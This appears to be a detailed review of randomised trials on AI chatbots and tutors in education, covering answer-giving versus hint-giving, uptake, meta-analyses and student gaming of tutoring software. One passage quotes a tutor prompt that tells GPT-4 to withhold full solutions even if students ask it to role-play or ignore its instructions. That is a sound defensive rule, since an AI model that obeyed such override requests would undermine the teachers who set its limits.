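*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial comparing direct answers with hints at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

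The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help students had during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group also had a plain chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked like ChatGPT. The third had an AI tutor that used the same model and interface but had instructions to give hints. Teachers and research staff made sure nobody opened other websites.

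These are the average marks out of 100, with the estimated effect of each tool added to the control group's average:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the control group, practice marks were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 marks, or about 0.19 SD, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 10 marks.

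Practice marks more than doubled among students who used the tutor, but in the exam these students did about as well as the control group, who had a textbook. The margin of error for the difference in exam marks is about 2.5 marks either way, so the tutor is unlikely to have raised or lowered them by much.

Students did not notice this. The chatbot group did not think the chatbot had reduced their learning, and the tutor group believed the tutor had significantly improved their exam performance. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

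### What the tutor's instructions contained

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the hidden instructions for one problem, which is to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0.

For the plain chatbot, GPT-4 received a short prompt containing the problem and instructions to help the student through it, but also to follow the student's requests carefully. A student who asked for the answer usually got one.

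The tutor's instructions were much longer. GPT-4 had to ask what the student had tried and wait for a reply before helping. It had to explain any mistake, start with as little information as possible, and add more only if the student was still stuck. A hint could include the next step but never the full solution, even if the student asked GPT-4 to play a role or ignore its instructions. GPT-4 could tell students whether their own answers were right.

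The tutor also had notes from the school's teachers, which included the correct answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it. The teachers warned that some students would take the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3, and suggested what to say to them. If a student had not started, the tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The two tools therefore differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers away. Separating the two effects would take four groups, and the trial had only two of them:

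| | Gives the answer on request | Gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Without teachers' solutions | Plain chatbot: 5.4 marks below control | Not tested |
| With teachers' solutions | Not tested | AI tutor: 0.4 marks below control |

The missing group at the bottom left matters most now, because it is closest to a student asking a current chatbot for answers.

### Whether wrong answers caused the harm

GPT-4 was often wrong in 2023. Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer 51% of the time, and made reasoning errors in 42% of its replies and arithmetic errors in 8%.

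The researchers then used the paired practice and exam problems to test whether these errors had misled students. If students had learned faulty methods from the chatbot, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The chatbot's reasoning errors sharply lowered practice marks but had no detectable effect on marks for the matching exam problems.

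The chatbot's arithmetic errors and reasoning errors lowered practice marks by similar amounts. High-school students know arithmetic fairly well, so those who read the chatbot's working should have caught the arithmetic errors more often. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying answers, and that this did more harm than the chatbot's errors.

The students' messages support this. Users of the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer. Users of the tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt. They also spent 13% longer with their tool.

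The chatbot's errors may have done some of the harm. Exam marks tended to be lower where the chatbot had made arithmetic errors, although this result was just short of statistical significance. On problems the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, compared with 5.4 overall. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about two-thirds of the harm would have remained if the chatbot had made no errors. But the 3.5-mark estimate has a margin of error of about 5 marks either way, so an error-free chatbot might have done no harm.

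In the same analysis, the chatbot raised practice marks by about 36 on problems it always got right, slightly more than the tutor did. The tutor's large lead in practice therefore came mainly from having the right answers, and giving hints probably contributed little to it. The evidence for hints comes from the exam, where the tutor group scored about 6 marks higher than the chatbot group on problems matching those the chatbot always got right.

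### A trial in which an ordinary chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of the Turkish result for an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Everyone could use the web and a short introductory text. Half the sessions also allowed any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account with no special instructions. Without help, students then took a five-question test and, about a week later, took a ten-question test and wrote another essay.

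About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. On the first test, students in the control group got 56% of the questions right, and those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations, or SD, in the October 2026 version of the paper). A week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, and the second essays by students with access to AI were 0.24 SD better. Both later results are borderline. If access to AI had no effect, differences at least that large would arise by chance 7% to 8% of the time.

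Cheating may have inflated the immediate gain. On the exit survey, 1% of the control group admitted using unauthorised help during the first test, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher in the AI group. Excluding those students reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody admitted cheating on the second test, and the supervisors saw none, so cheating is less likely to have affected the later result, though that result is less precise.

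Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sort students by how they had used it. Of the AI users, 61% had worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had got it to do the work, and 27% had done both. This table compares each group with the control group, in SD:

| Use of ChatGPT | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
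| Explanations (46 students) | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both (20 students) | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Doing the work (7 students) | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays than anyone else, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students who sought explanations wrote first essays that were hardly better than the control group's. Their later essays may have been slightly better, but the gain is too uncertain to rely on. The July version of the paper put more emphasis on lasting writing gains among students who sought explanations. It also classified 32% of AI users as having ChatGPT do the work, compared with 9% in the October version.

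Seven students are too few to show the effect of copying, and the count depends on who classifies the conversations, since an AI model that read the same ones put 18 students in the copying group. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 mostly junior software engineers who already knew the programming language Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio helps programs do several things at once, and one task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Half the engineers had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz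 without AI.

According to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about 25% of the other group's score. The Turkish trial's 17% is a relative fall, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may have been good practice for those questions. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, so they learned less without clearly saving time.

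Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company published a result unfavorable to products like its own.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two people had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%, though two other people might have had a quite different average.

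Spending longer did not guarantee learning. The slowest group, four engineers who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix problems in their code, took 31 minutes and had the lowest average score, 24%. They may have been struggling anyway, which would explain both the time and the score.

Other research has found no link between how students use AI and what they learn. In *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), one group of students used AI heavily for explanations and finding bugs but rarely had it write code. They did no better or worse on assessments taken without AI than students with other habits. These students had a whole course to learn the material in other ways, so how they used AI may have mattered less than it does in a 35-minute experiment.

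### Steering students away from answers

Randomly assigning students to different ways of using AI gives a fairer test of those methods. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, steering students away from having AI do the work raised their later test scores. The gain was 0.18 SD for the Turkish tutor compared with the plain chatbot, 0.13 to 0.14 SD for requiring students to take notes, 0.22 SD for written advice on using AI, and 0.78 SD for a set sequence of prompts, though that last trial had only 95 undergraduates.

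Bassner and colleagues gave some programming students at the Technical University of Munich an AI tutor designed to guide them, and gave others unrestricted ChatGPT. Both groups did better than a group without AI on a 90-minute exercise. On a supervised test of what they had learned, neither did better than the group without AI, and there was little difference between the tutor and ChatGPT groups. This trial comes closest to repeating the Turkish comparison, but it did not find the same advantage for the tutor.

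Franco and colleagues taught Esperanto to 572 students at the University of Nottingham. Some could use ChatGPT while they practised, and some of those were also given written advice on using it to learn. The advice reduced the number of questions students pasted into ChatGPT, but it did not raise their exam scores.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes fixed the study period at 35 minutes and gave students little else to do. Both groups used nearly all of that time, so students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. At home, students can stop early instead, and homework times in the Chinese county did fall. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their result does not mean that widespread AI use will increase learning.

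Free time cannot explain everything, because what students do with their time also matters. The Turkish students practised in supervised lessons and still learned less with the plain chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin's engineers spent almost as long on the task with AI as without it. In Nottingham, students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions in about the same time.

The tasks also differed. The Middlebury tests asked about facts and concepts, which a student can learn by reading a good explanation from ChatGPT. The Turkish exam required methods students had just practised, so copying the practice answers meant missing the preparation. A chatbot could therefore help a student learn what carbon capture is but harm one who needs to practise solving equations.

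Participants also had different reasons to copy. In Turkey, marks for practice counted towards students' grades, as homework marks often do, so students benefited immediately from copying a correct answer. Shen and Tamkin told the engineers to work as fast as they could, although the engineers knew that a quiz would follow. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn. Each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, but so did each point for the essay, so these students had some reason to copy too. They may also have been unusually keen, since they had volunteered for a study of learning and their average SAT score was nearly 1,400.

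The delay before the test may also matter. The Turkish students and the engineers took their tests right after practising, so neither trial shows whether the losses would have grown or faded over time. At Middlebury, the gain in test scores was about half as large after a week, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a decline. An immediate test may also understate what students lose by copying, just as immediate testing hid the disadvantage of rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment.

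Nobody has varied all of these conditions within one trial. The most useful next step would be to repeat the Turkish trial with a current chatbot, add a group whose chatbot gives correct answers on request, and test everyone again a month later. Kumar and colleagues found that people learned more when they tried a problem before seeing an explanation, so the trial could also include a group that gets the full answer only after an attempt.

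### Averages across many studies

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of studies on generative AI and maths learning, and it is updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52 SD in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

That average is much more encouraging than the results of the trials above, but the estimates varied widely with the teacher's role. The estimate was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, 0.21 SD where students used AI with no teacher involved (as they usually do for homework), and 0.09 SD where AI replaced a teacher. Both of the smaller estimates are compatible with no effect. Only 20 of the 37 studies assigned people or classes at random, and only three tested students after a delay.

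The studies do not settle whether hints work better than answers. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated almost the same effect for tools modified to improve their maths or teaching (0.51 SD) as for unmodified tools (0.54 SD). However, the modifications included much more than withholding answers, and the two sets of studies differed in many other ways.

Such averages can also count assisted performance as learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found better performance with AI, but unchanged or lower ability without it afterwards. Strohmaier and colleagues included only studies that measured maths performance, but they did not require students to take the test without AI.

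The choice of test can reverse a result. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by about 0.48 SD but lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD. The trial would count as strong evidence for chatbots in a meta-analysis that used the practice scores.

Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem by pooling only randomised studies that tested students without AI and compared them with a group that had no AI. Across 14 such studies, the average gain was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is less than half of the *LLAMA LIMA* figure. The type of test may explain the difference, but so could the subjects, because the 14 studies also cover medicine, languages and programming. They include both AI tutors and plain chatbots, so the average is little help in deciding which of the two a student should use.

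Earlier meta-analyses had worse problems. In 2025, Wang and Fan reported large benefits from ChatGPT in a widely cited paper. Within a week, František Bartoš and colleagues had reanalysed the data and found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. O'Neill later examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them.

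Strohmaier and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in their collection, but they had to remove two studies from the latest version. They had misclassified one study's control group, and the other study used a different team's data without acknowledgment.

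## AI tutors in classrooms and courses: trials and take-up

Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did, but it did not raise exam marks. Other tutors have done better, at least with students who used them.

### Tutoring under favourable conditions

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor they had built for a Harvard physics course. The 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, judging by tests straight after the lessons.

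The class was a demanding comparison because Greg Kestin has students work on problems together while he gives feedback, and mostly saves direct explanations for afterwards. According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor was instructed to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try before seeing the answer. The team also wrote instructions for each lesson (Harvard, 2024). The result therefore comes from two lessons that experienced teachers had planned in detail, and the tests came too soon to show what students remembered.

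In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) prepared their AI tutors far less, giving 13 tutors built on ordinary models two short sets of instructions. They compared these with expert human tutors. The 2,383 participants took a practice version of the maths or verbal section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor by typed chat, with a human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test without help.

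The AI group improved by 6.2 percentage points more than the video group, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Its gain was 0.6 points smaller than the human-tutored group's. Because an imprecise study could miss a larger gap, the researchers used an equivalence test. They treated any gap under about 4 points (0.25 SD) as too small to matter, then checked whether the whole margin of error fell inside that limit. The margin ran from 2.2 points in favour of human tutors to 1.0 in favour of AI, so the two groups' gains counted as equivalent overall. They also counted as equivalent in maths, but not in the verbal section.

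An hour with the cheapest model cost about 7 cents, compared with an assumed $75 for a human tutor. But nobody in the trial practised GRE questions alone, so part of the gain may have come from the practice rather than the tutoring. The participants were paid adults, and they took the second test immediately after the session. Handshake AI, which funded the work, invited about 70,000 students through its platform, and the researchers excluded sessions that were incomplete or showed little effort. The trial therefore shows what an AI tutor can do for someone who works with it for an hour, but not how many students would do that.

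### Offering a tutor and using it

Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 100 students chosen at random, and 40 of them use it. Each user gains five marks on the exam, and the other 60 gain nothing:

| Students offered the tutor | Number | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Used it | 40 | 5 marks |
| Never used it | 60 | 0 marks |
| Everyone | 100 | 2 marks |

Offering students the tutor raises their average mark by two, and using it raises the marks of the 40% who do by an average of five. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the first figure, because it can't count on every student using it. Researchers measure the effect of the offer by comparing all the students who had access, whether or not they used the tutor, with those who had no access. They can then estimate the effect of use by dividing by the share of users (2 ÷ 0.4 = 5), provided the offer didn't affect the marks of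 the 60% who didn't use the tutor.

Comparing the 40 users with the 60 non-users would not isolate the tutor's effect. If the users were keener students who would have scored eight marks higher anyway, the tutor would appear to raise scores by 13 marks when it actually raised them by five.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils who were offered Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. Of those who took the first test, 31% missed the final one (28% of the Medly group and 33% of the comparison group). If the pupils who dropped out of the two groups differed in ability or effort, the estimated effect of offering Medly could be too high or too low.

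### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial by Google and the organisation Fab AI with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The trial randomly assigned half the maths classes in each school and year group to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which asks questions and gives hints, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their normal lessons.

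The teachers led the sessions, writing the opening prompts, introducing each topic, and pairing students at a shared tablet or computer. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. The researchers had set up every account to run only Guided Learning.

Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the classes with Gemini, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used the tool. Google equates the gain to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, but in many of those countries students typically progress little in a year.

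The report also gives a gain of 0.38 SD for the 69% of students who used Gemini for at least 12 hours, but the effect of the offer, 0.26 SD, is the safer figure. The 0.38 is close to the result of dividing 0.26 by 69%, a method that credits the entire gain to students who reached 12 hours, though a student who stopped at 11 presumably learned something too. The report's own estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give only 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

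Stronger students gained much more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below. The researchers suspect that low motivation and poor reading and computer skills held weaker students back.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from AI, because the Gemini classes had devices, pair work and a new four-part lesson plan as well. All the teachers had the same training, so training alone can't explain the difference, but no classes in the trial followed the four-part lesson with a textbook.

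### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended small-group catch-up sessions, timetabled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. Pupils in randomly chosen year groups spent those sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available for hints. The other year groups carried on as before, often with different practice software.

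The offer raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, or 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more. The gain per hour of practice was within the range other research has found for Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out some benefit from the tutor, but practice alone could explain the gain.

The message records help to explain this. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps.

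Pupils who give bare answers aren't necessarily lazy, since a tutor that keeps asking questions will get short replies. The low number of messages after mistakes is harder to excuse, because pupils have the most reason to ask for help when they have just got a question wrong. The tutor was also free, on the same screen and available during a compulsory lesson.

In January 2026, Khan Academy set its tutor, Khanmigo, to open by default soon after the page loaded. Philip Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A more thorough redesign, in which Khanmigo joins in throughout practice, came too late for the trial. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

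Sal Khan was more hopeful. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he chose to "anchor on" a different result, a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. This figure adjusts the second-year effect to account for pupils who had left the catch-up sessions, often because their maths had improved. It is a fair estimate of the sessions' effect on pupils who stayed, though it will be too high if those who left kept some of the benefit. It doesn't measure the effect of talking to Khanmigo, because pupils could attend every session without sending it a message.

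Younger children can ignore an AI tutor just as easily. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave primary-school pupils time in school to use an AI reading platform, but nearly half of those who had no adult working with them never used it.

### A university assistant that few students opened

The most discouraging result comes from a University of Maryland trial, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructors selected. The university's provost, who later co-wrote the paper, had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

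In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

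But in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so for a single session. If using it had caused the whole loss across all courses, users' grades would have fallen by an average of nearly 2 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That isn't plausible for such light use, since it exceeds even the large loss in the Chinese county, where many students had handed over their homework for months.

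The offer might have affected students who never opened the assistant. Some may have taken an official AI tool as permission to use ChatGPT more freely, or instructors may have changed how they ran their courses. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With only 15 in each, a few strict graders could shift the average, and final grades are less uniform than scores on a common closed-book exam. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the result. It is weak evidence that the assistant harmed the students who used it.

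The study by Liu and colleagues provides even less evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutor mode, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Liu and colleagues caution that the findings do not establish what a tutor with more guidance would do.

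### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

Students can get hints from general-purpose chatbots without a special product. ChatGPT has a study mode that works through a problem step by step instead of giving a complete answer. USC Upstate, a public university in South Carolina, tells its students to type "Turn on Study Mode" to start it. Gemini has Guided Learning, and in 2025 Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude that prompts students to explain how they would approach a problem before helping.

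These modes can change what a chatbot does. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question and 2% gave a direct solution. Conversations in which students mainly wanted the answer accounted for only 5% of messages. However, the students were sitting beside a partner in a lesson, and their accounts had no other mode.

On a personal account, students normally choose the mode themselves. When OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, students could turn it on or off mid-conversation. There seem to be no public figures on how many students choose these modes for homework, or how many leave them once they get stuck. The Maryland trial isn't encouraging, since nearly all the instructors left their assistant set to give direct answers, and they had less reason than their students to want a shortcut.

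### Whether teacher direction explains the results

Gemini did well where teachers built lessons around it, and Khanmigo was little used where pupils had to ask for help. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested more directly whether AI helps when teachers shape its use. They helped instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Some instructors built coaches that asked questions, while others built practice tutors or characters for students to interview in a business simulation.

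| Trial | Who decided how students used the AI | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Teachers, lesson by lesson | +0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors, through tools they designed | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Teachers ran the practice, but pupils chose whether to ask the tutor | +0.06 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly students | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

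Li and colleagues measured learning with exams taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, so assisted performance can't account for the gain. However, the margin of error is wide, and the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half an SD. Instructors who design a new tool may also rethink their teaching, and the effect of that can't be separated from the effect of the AI in this trial. Students' use of the tools also varied. One instructor said that some students used theirs a lot "while the rest used it once".

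The pattern in the table has other possible explanations. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini may have added more there than Khanmigo could in Tennessee, where many comparison groups already had practice software. The Sierra Leone classes also used newer and stronger models than the Maryland assistant. Maryland's instructors had some control too, since they could choose the materials and the mode, but they mostly didn't use that control.

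Having an adult in the room is not enough. In the Tennessee sessions, pupils ignored the tutor even though a teacher or specialist was in charge. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, encouragement from adults got children to use the reading platform more, but according to Oreopoulos and Low this did not raise achievement.

It may matter whether the task itself requires students to work with the tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) required some pupils to use an AI tutor after a mistake in a short maths exercise. Help from the tutor made pupils more likely to get the next question right. On a test about a week later, the most promising results came when the tutor was part of a routine in which pupils had to get several questions right in a row, but even those gains were borderline.

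Teachers can also influence how much pupils use an AI tutor by assigning the problems. In an Arizona district, they assigned work on Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor that talks and draws. Barshay reports that half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software. Only 6% used the site for half an hour a week. The half who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher in the end-of-year test than similar pupils who did less, but they may have been more motivated.

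A trial in India offers a way to isolate the teacher's effect. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and varied how much support the schools had in running it. An AI version would also need to compare types of software, with half the classes using an AI tutor and half using practice software with fixed hints. Within each half, some teachers would plan and lead the activity, as in Sierra Leone, while others would let students decide when to ask for help. Every class would spend the same time on the work and take the same closed-book test a few months later.

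If the teacher-led classes did equally well with either kind of software, the benefit would come from the lesson plan. If AI helped only in those classes, schools would have good reason to pay for teachers' planning time along with the tutor. The researchers could also leave the tutor available at home without assigning any work on it. Records of who opened it, and whether they asked for a hint or the answer, would show how much students' classroom habits carried over to homework.

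## When reliance becomes dependence

A student who asks an AI tutor for the answer may be short of time, stuck, or no longer willing to try a problem alone. The request looks the same in each case, so usage records can show reliance but not dependence.

Reliance is often sensible. A student who looks up the formula for the volume of a cone and then solves the problem has lost nothing. Over-reliance means accepting wrong help or taking help the student did not need. To detect it, researchers need to know whether the reply was right or whether the student could have managed alone. They can plant errors, as in the statistics study, or test students beforehand. If a student solves three equations unaided on Monday and asks for the answer to a similar one on Tuesday, the help was probably unnecessary.

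Dependence is a lasting loss of willingness or ability to work without the tool. To show dependence, researchers need to compare what a student could do before using the tool with what the same student can do some time after losing access to it.

A student can get a low exam mark without being dependent on AI. Luis pasted his homework into a chatbot, missed the practice that Dana got from doing hers, and scored three out of ten on Friday's test. If two weeks of working alone would bring him level with her, he has missed some learning but is not dependent.

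Doctors offer a clearer case of possible loss, because they already had the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. A fifteen-year-old who never learned to solve simultaneous equations has no such skill to lose. Yuhe Ke and colleagues call the equivalent problem in medical training "never-skilling".

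### Clicking through to the answer

Students were getting answers out of teaching software long before chatbots existed. In *Gaming the System*, a short history of the subject, Baker dates the first report to 1973, when computers gave lessons by teletype.

Much of the later research used Cognitive Tutors, maths programs that offer hints in stages. The first hint on a step may state a general principle, while the last, called the bottom-out hint, nearly gives the answer. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger linked poorer learning to hint abuse, which means clicking through the hints to reach the answer. Ryan Baker wanted a term that also covered rapid guessing, such as typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts a number. One student called it "sleazing", so Baker held a naming contest, and the winning entry was "gaming the system".

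*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reported on 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were learning to draw scatterplots. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, using peripheral vision. They saw 24% of the pupils game the tutoring software at least once, though gaming took up only 3% of the time. Pupils who gamed more scored lower on the final test. Chatting took up 11% of the time but had no clear link with test scores.

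The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on that test. They had also known very little at the start, so the fairest comparison is with 24 pupils who started equally low but never gamed. Those pupils averaged 68%. With so few pupils, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Gaming seems to depend more on the lesson than on the pupil. Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, cite a year-long study of 22 algebra lessons in which differences between lessons explained more of the gaming than differences between students did. Abstract or unclear lessons had more of it. Baker recalls that a pupil told to stop gaming usually started again once the teacher walked away. That sounds like a settled habit, but a pupil who games a confusing lesson and works through a clear one is not dependent on hints.

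*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites research showing that gaming the software also predicts lower state test scores and college enrolment. But the same article links gaming to frustration, and students who find school hard might both game the software and do badly later.

### Finding it in the logs

Teaching software records the time of every click, so researchers can look for gaming without watching anyone. In this invented log, two students have to write the number of child tickets in the cinema problem if *a* of the 40 tickets are for adults:

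| Action | Sam | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the step | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Asks for the first hint | 2 | 41 |
| Asks for the second hint | 3 | 44 |
| Asks for the last hint, which gives 40 − *a* | 4 | 46 |
| Enters 40 − *a* | 7 | 78 |
| Next action, on the following step | 9, asks for a hint | 120, enters the right equation |

Sam asked for help before he could have read the question, then he copied the answer three seconds after seeing it. A rule that flags several requests within a few seconds would flag him, but it would also flag Priya, who went through the hints almost as fast. She had tried for 41 seconds before asking for hints. She then studied the answer in the last hint for 32 seconds, using it as a worked example, and did the next step alone.

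In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) estimated how long geometry students spent thinking about these last hints, which give the answer. Among 18 students, those who spent longer learned more (a correlation of about 0.5), and a second group of 19 showed a similar link. Careful students may also learn more for other reasons, but the result is a good argument against treating every request for the answer as abuse.

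How much gaming researchers find depends heavily on the software. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two people labelled log segments of eight actions each and found gaming in 33% of them. Many earlier studies found 3% to 10%, but rates of 20% to 40% are typical of similarly designed tutors. Huang and colleagues used an established set of 13 rules to detect gaming among 129 students on an algebra tutor and found no link between gaming and learning. Students triggered the rules more often on menu questions. In one version of the tutor, stronger students reached more of these questions, so they appeared to game more.

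Students can get an answer from a general chatbot with one message, so there is little timing to analyse. A student can also ask a thoughtful question and then paste in the reply unread. *RelianceScope* (2026) therefore combines the chats of 79 students with records of what they copied and how they edited their code. Schools don't have such records when students use a phone at home, and the records that do exist can be hard to interpret. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that students use educational chatbots more for answers than for dialogue, and mostly around deadlines, but this could just mean that they started late.

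### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven wrote in 2007 about the "assistance dilemma", or when software should give help and when it should withhold it. Too much help removes the thinking that the exercise is meant to prompt, but too little leaves a student guessing or stuck. The right amount also changes as the student learns. A beginner may need a complete solution to the first ticket problem, a hint on the second and no help by the tenth. A fixed rule will suit only some students. If the tutor makes everyone wait a minute for the last hint, Sam can look at his phone until it appears, while Priya loses time she would have spent studying the hint.

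One approach is for the software to judge when a student needs help. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested a logic tutor that predicted when students needed help and offered a partly worked step for them to complete. Students with this version requested fewer hints within 17 seconds of starting a step, which the researchers counted as asking too quickly. The researchers think the design prevented gaming, though students who get hints automatically also have less reason to ask for them.

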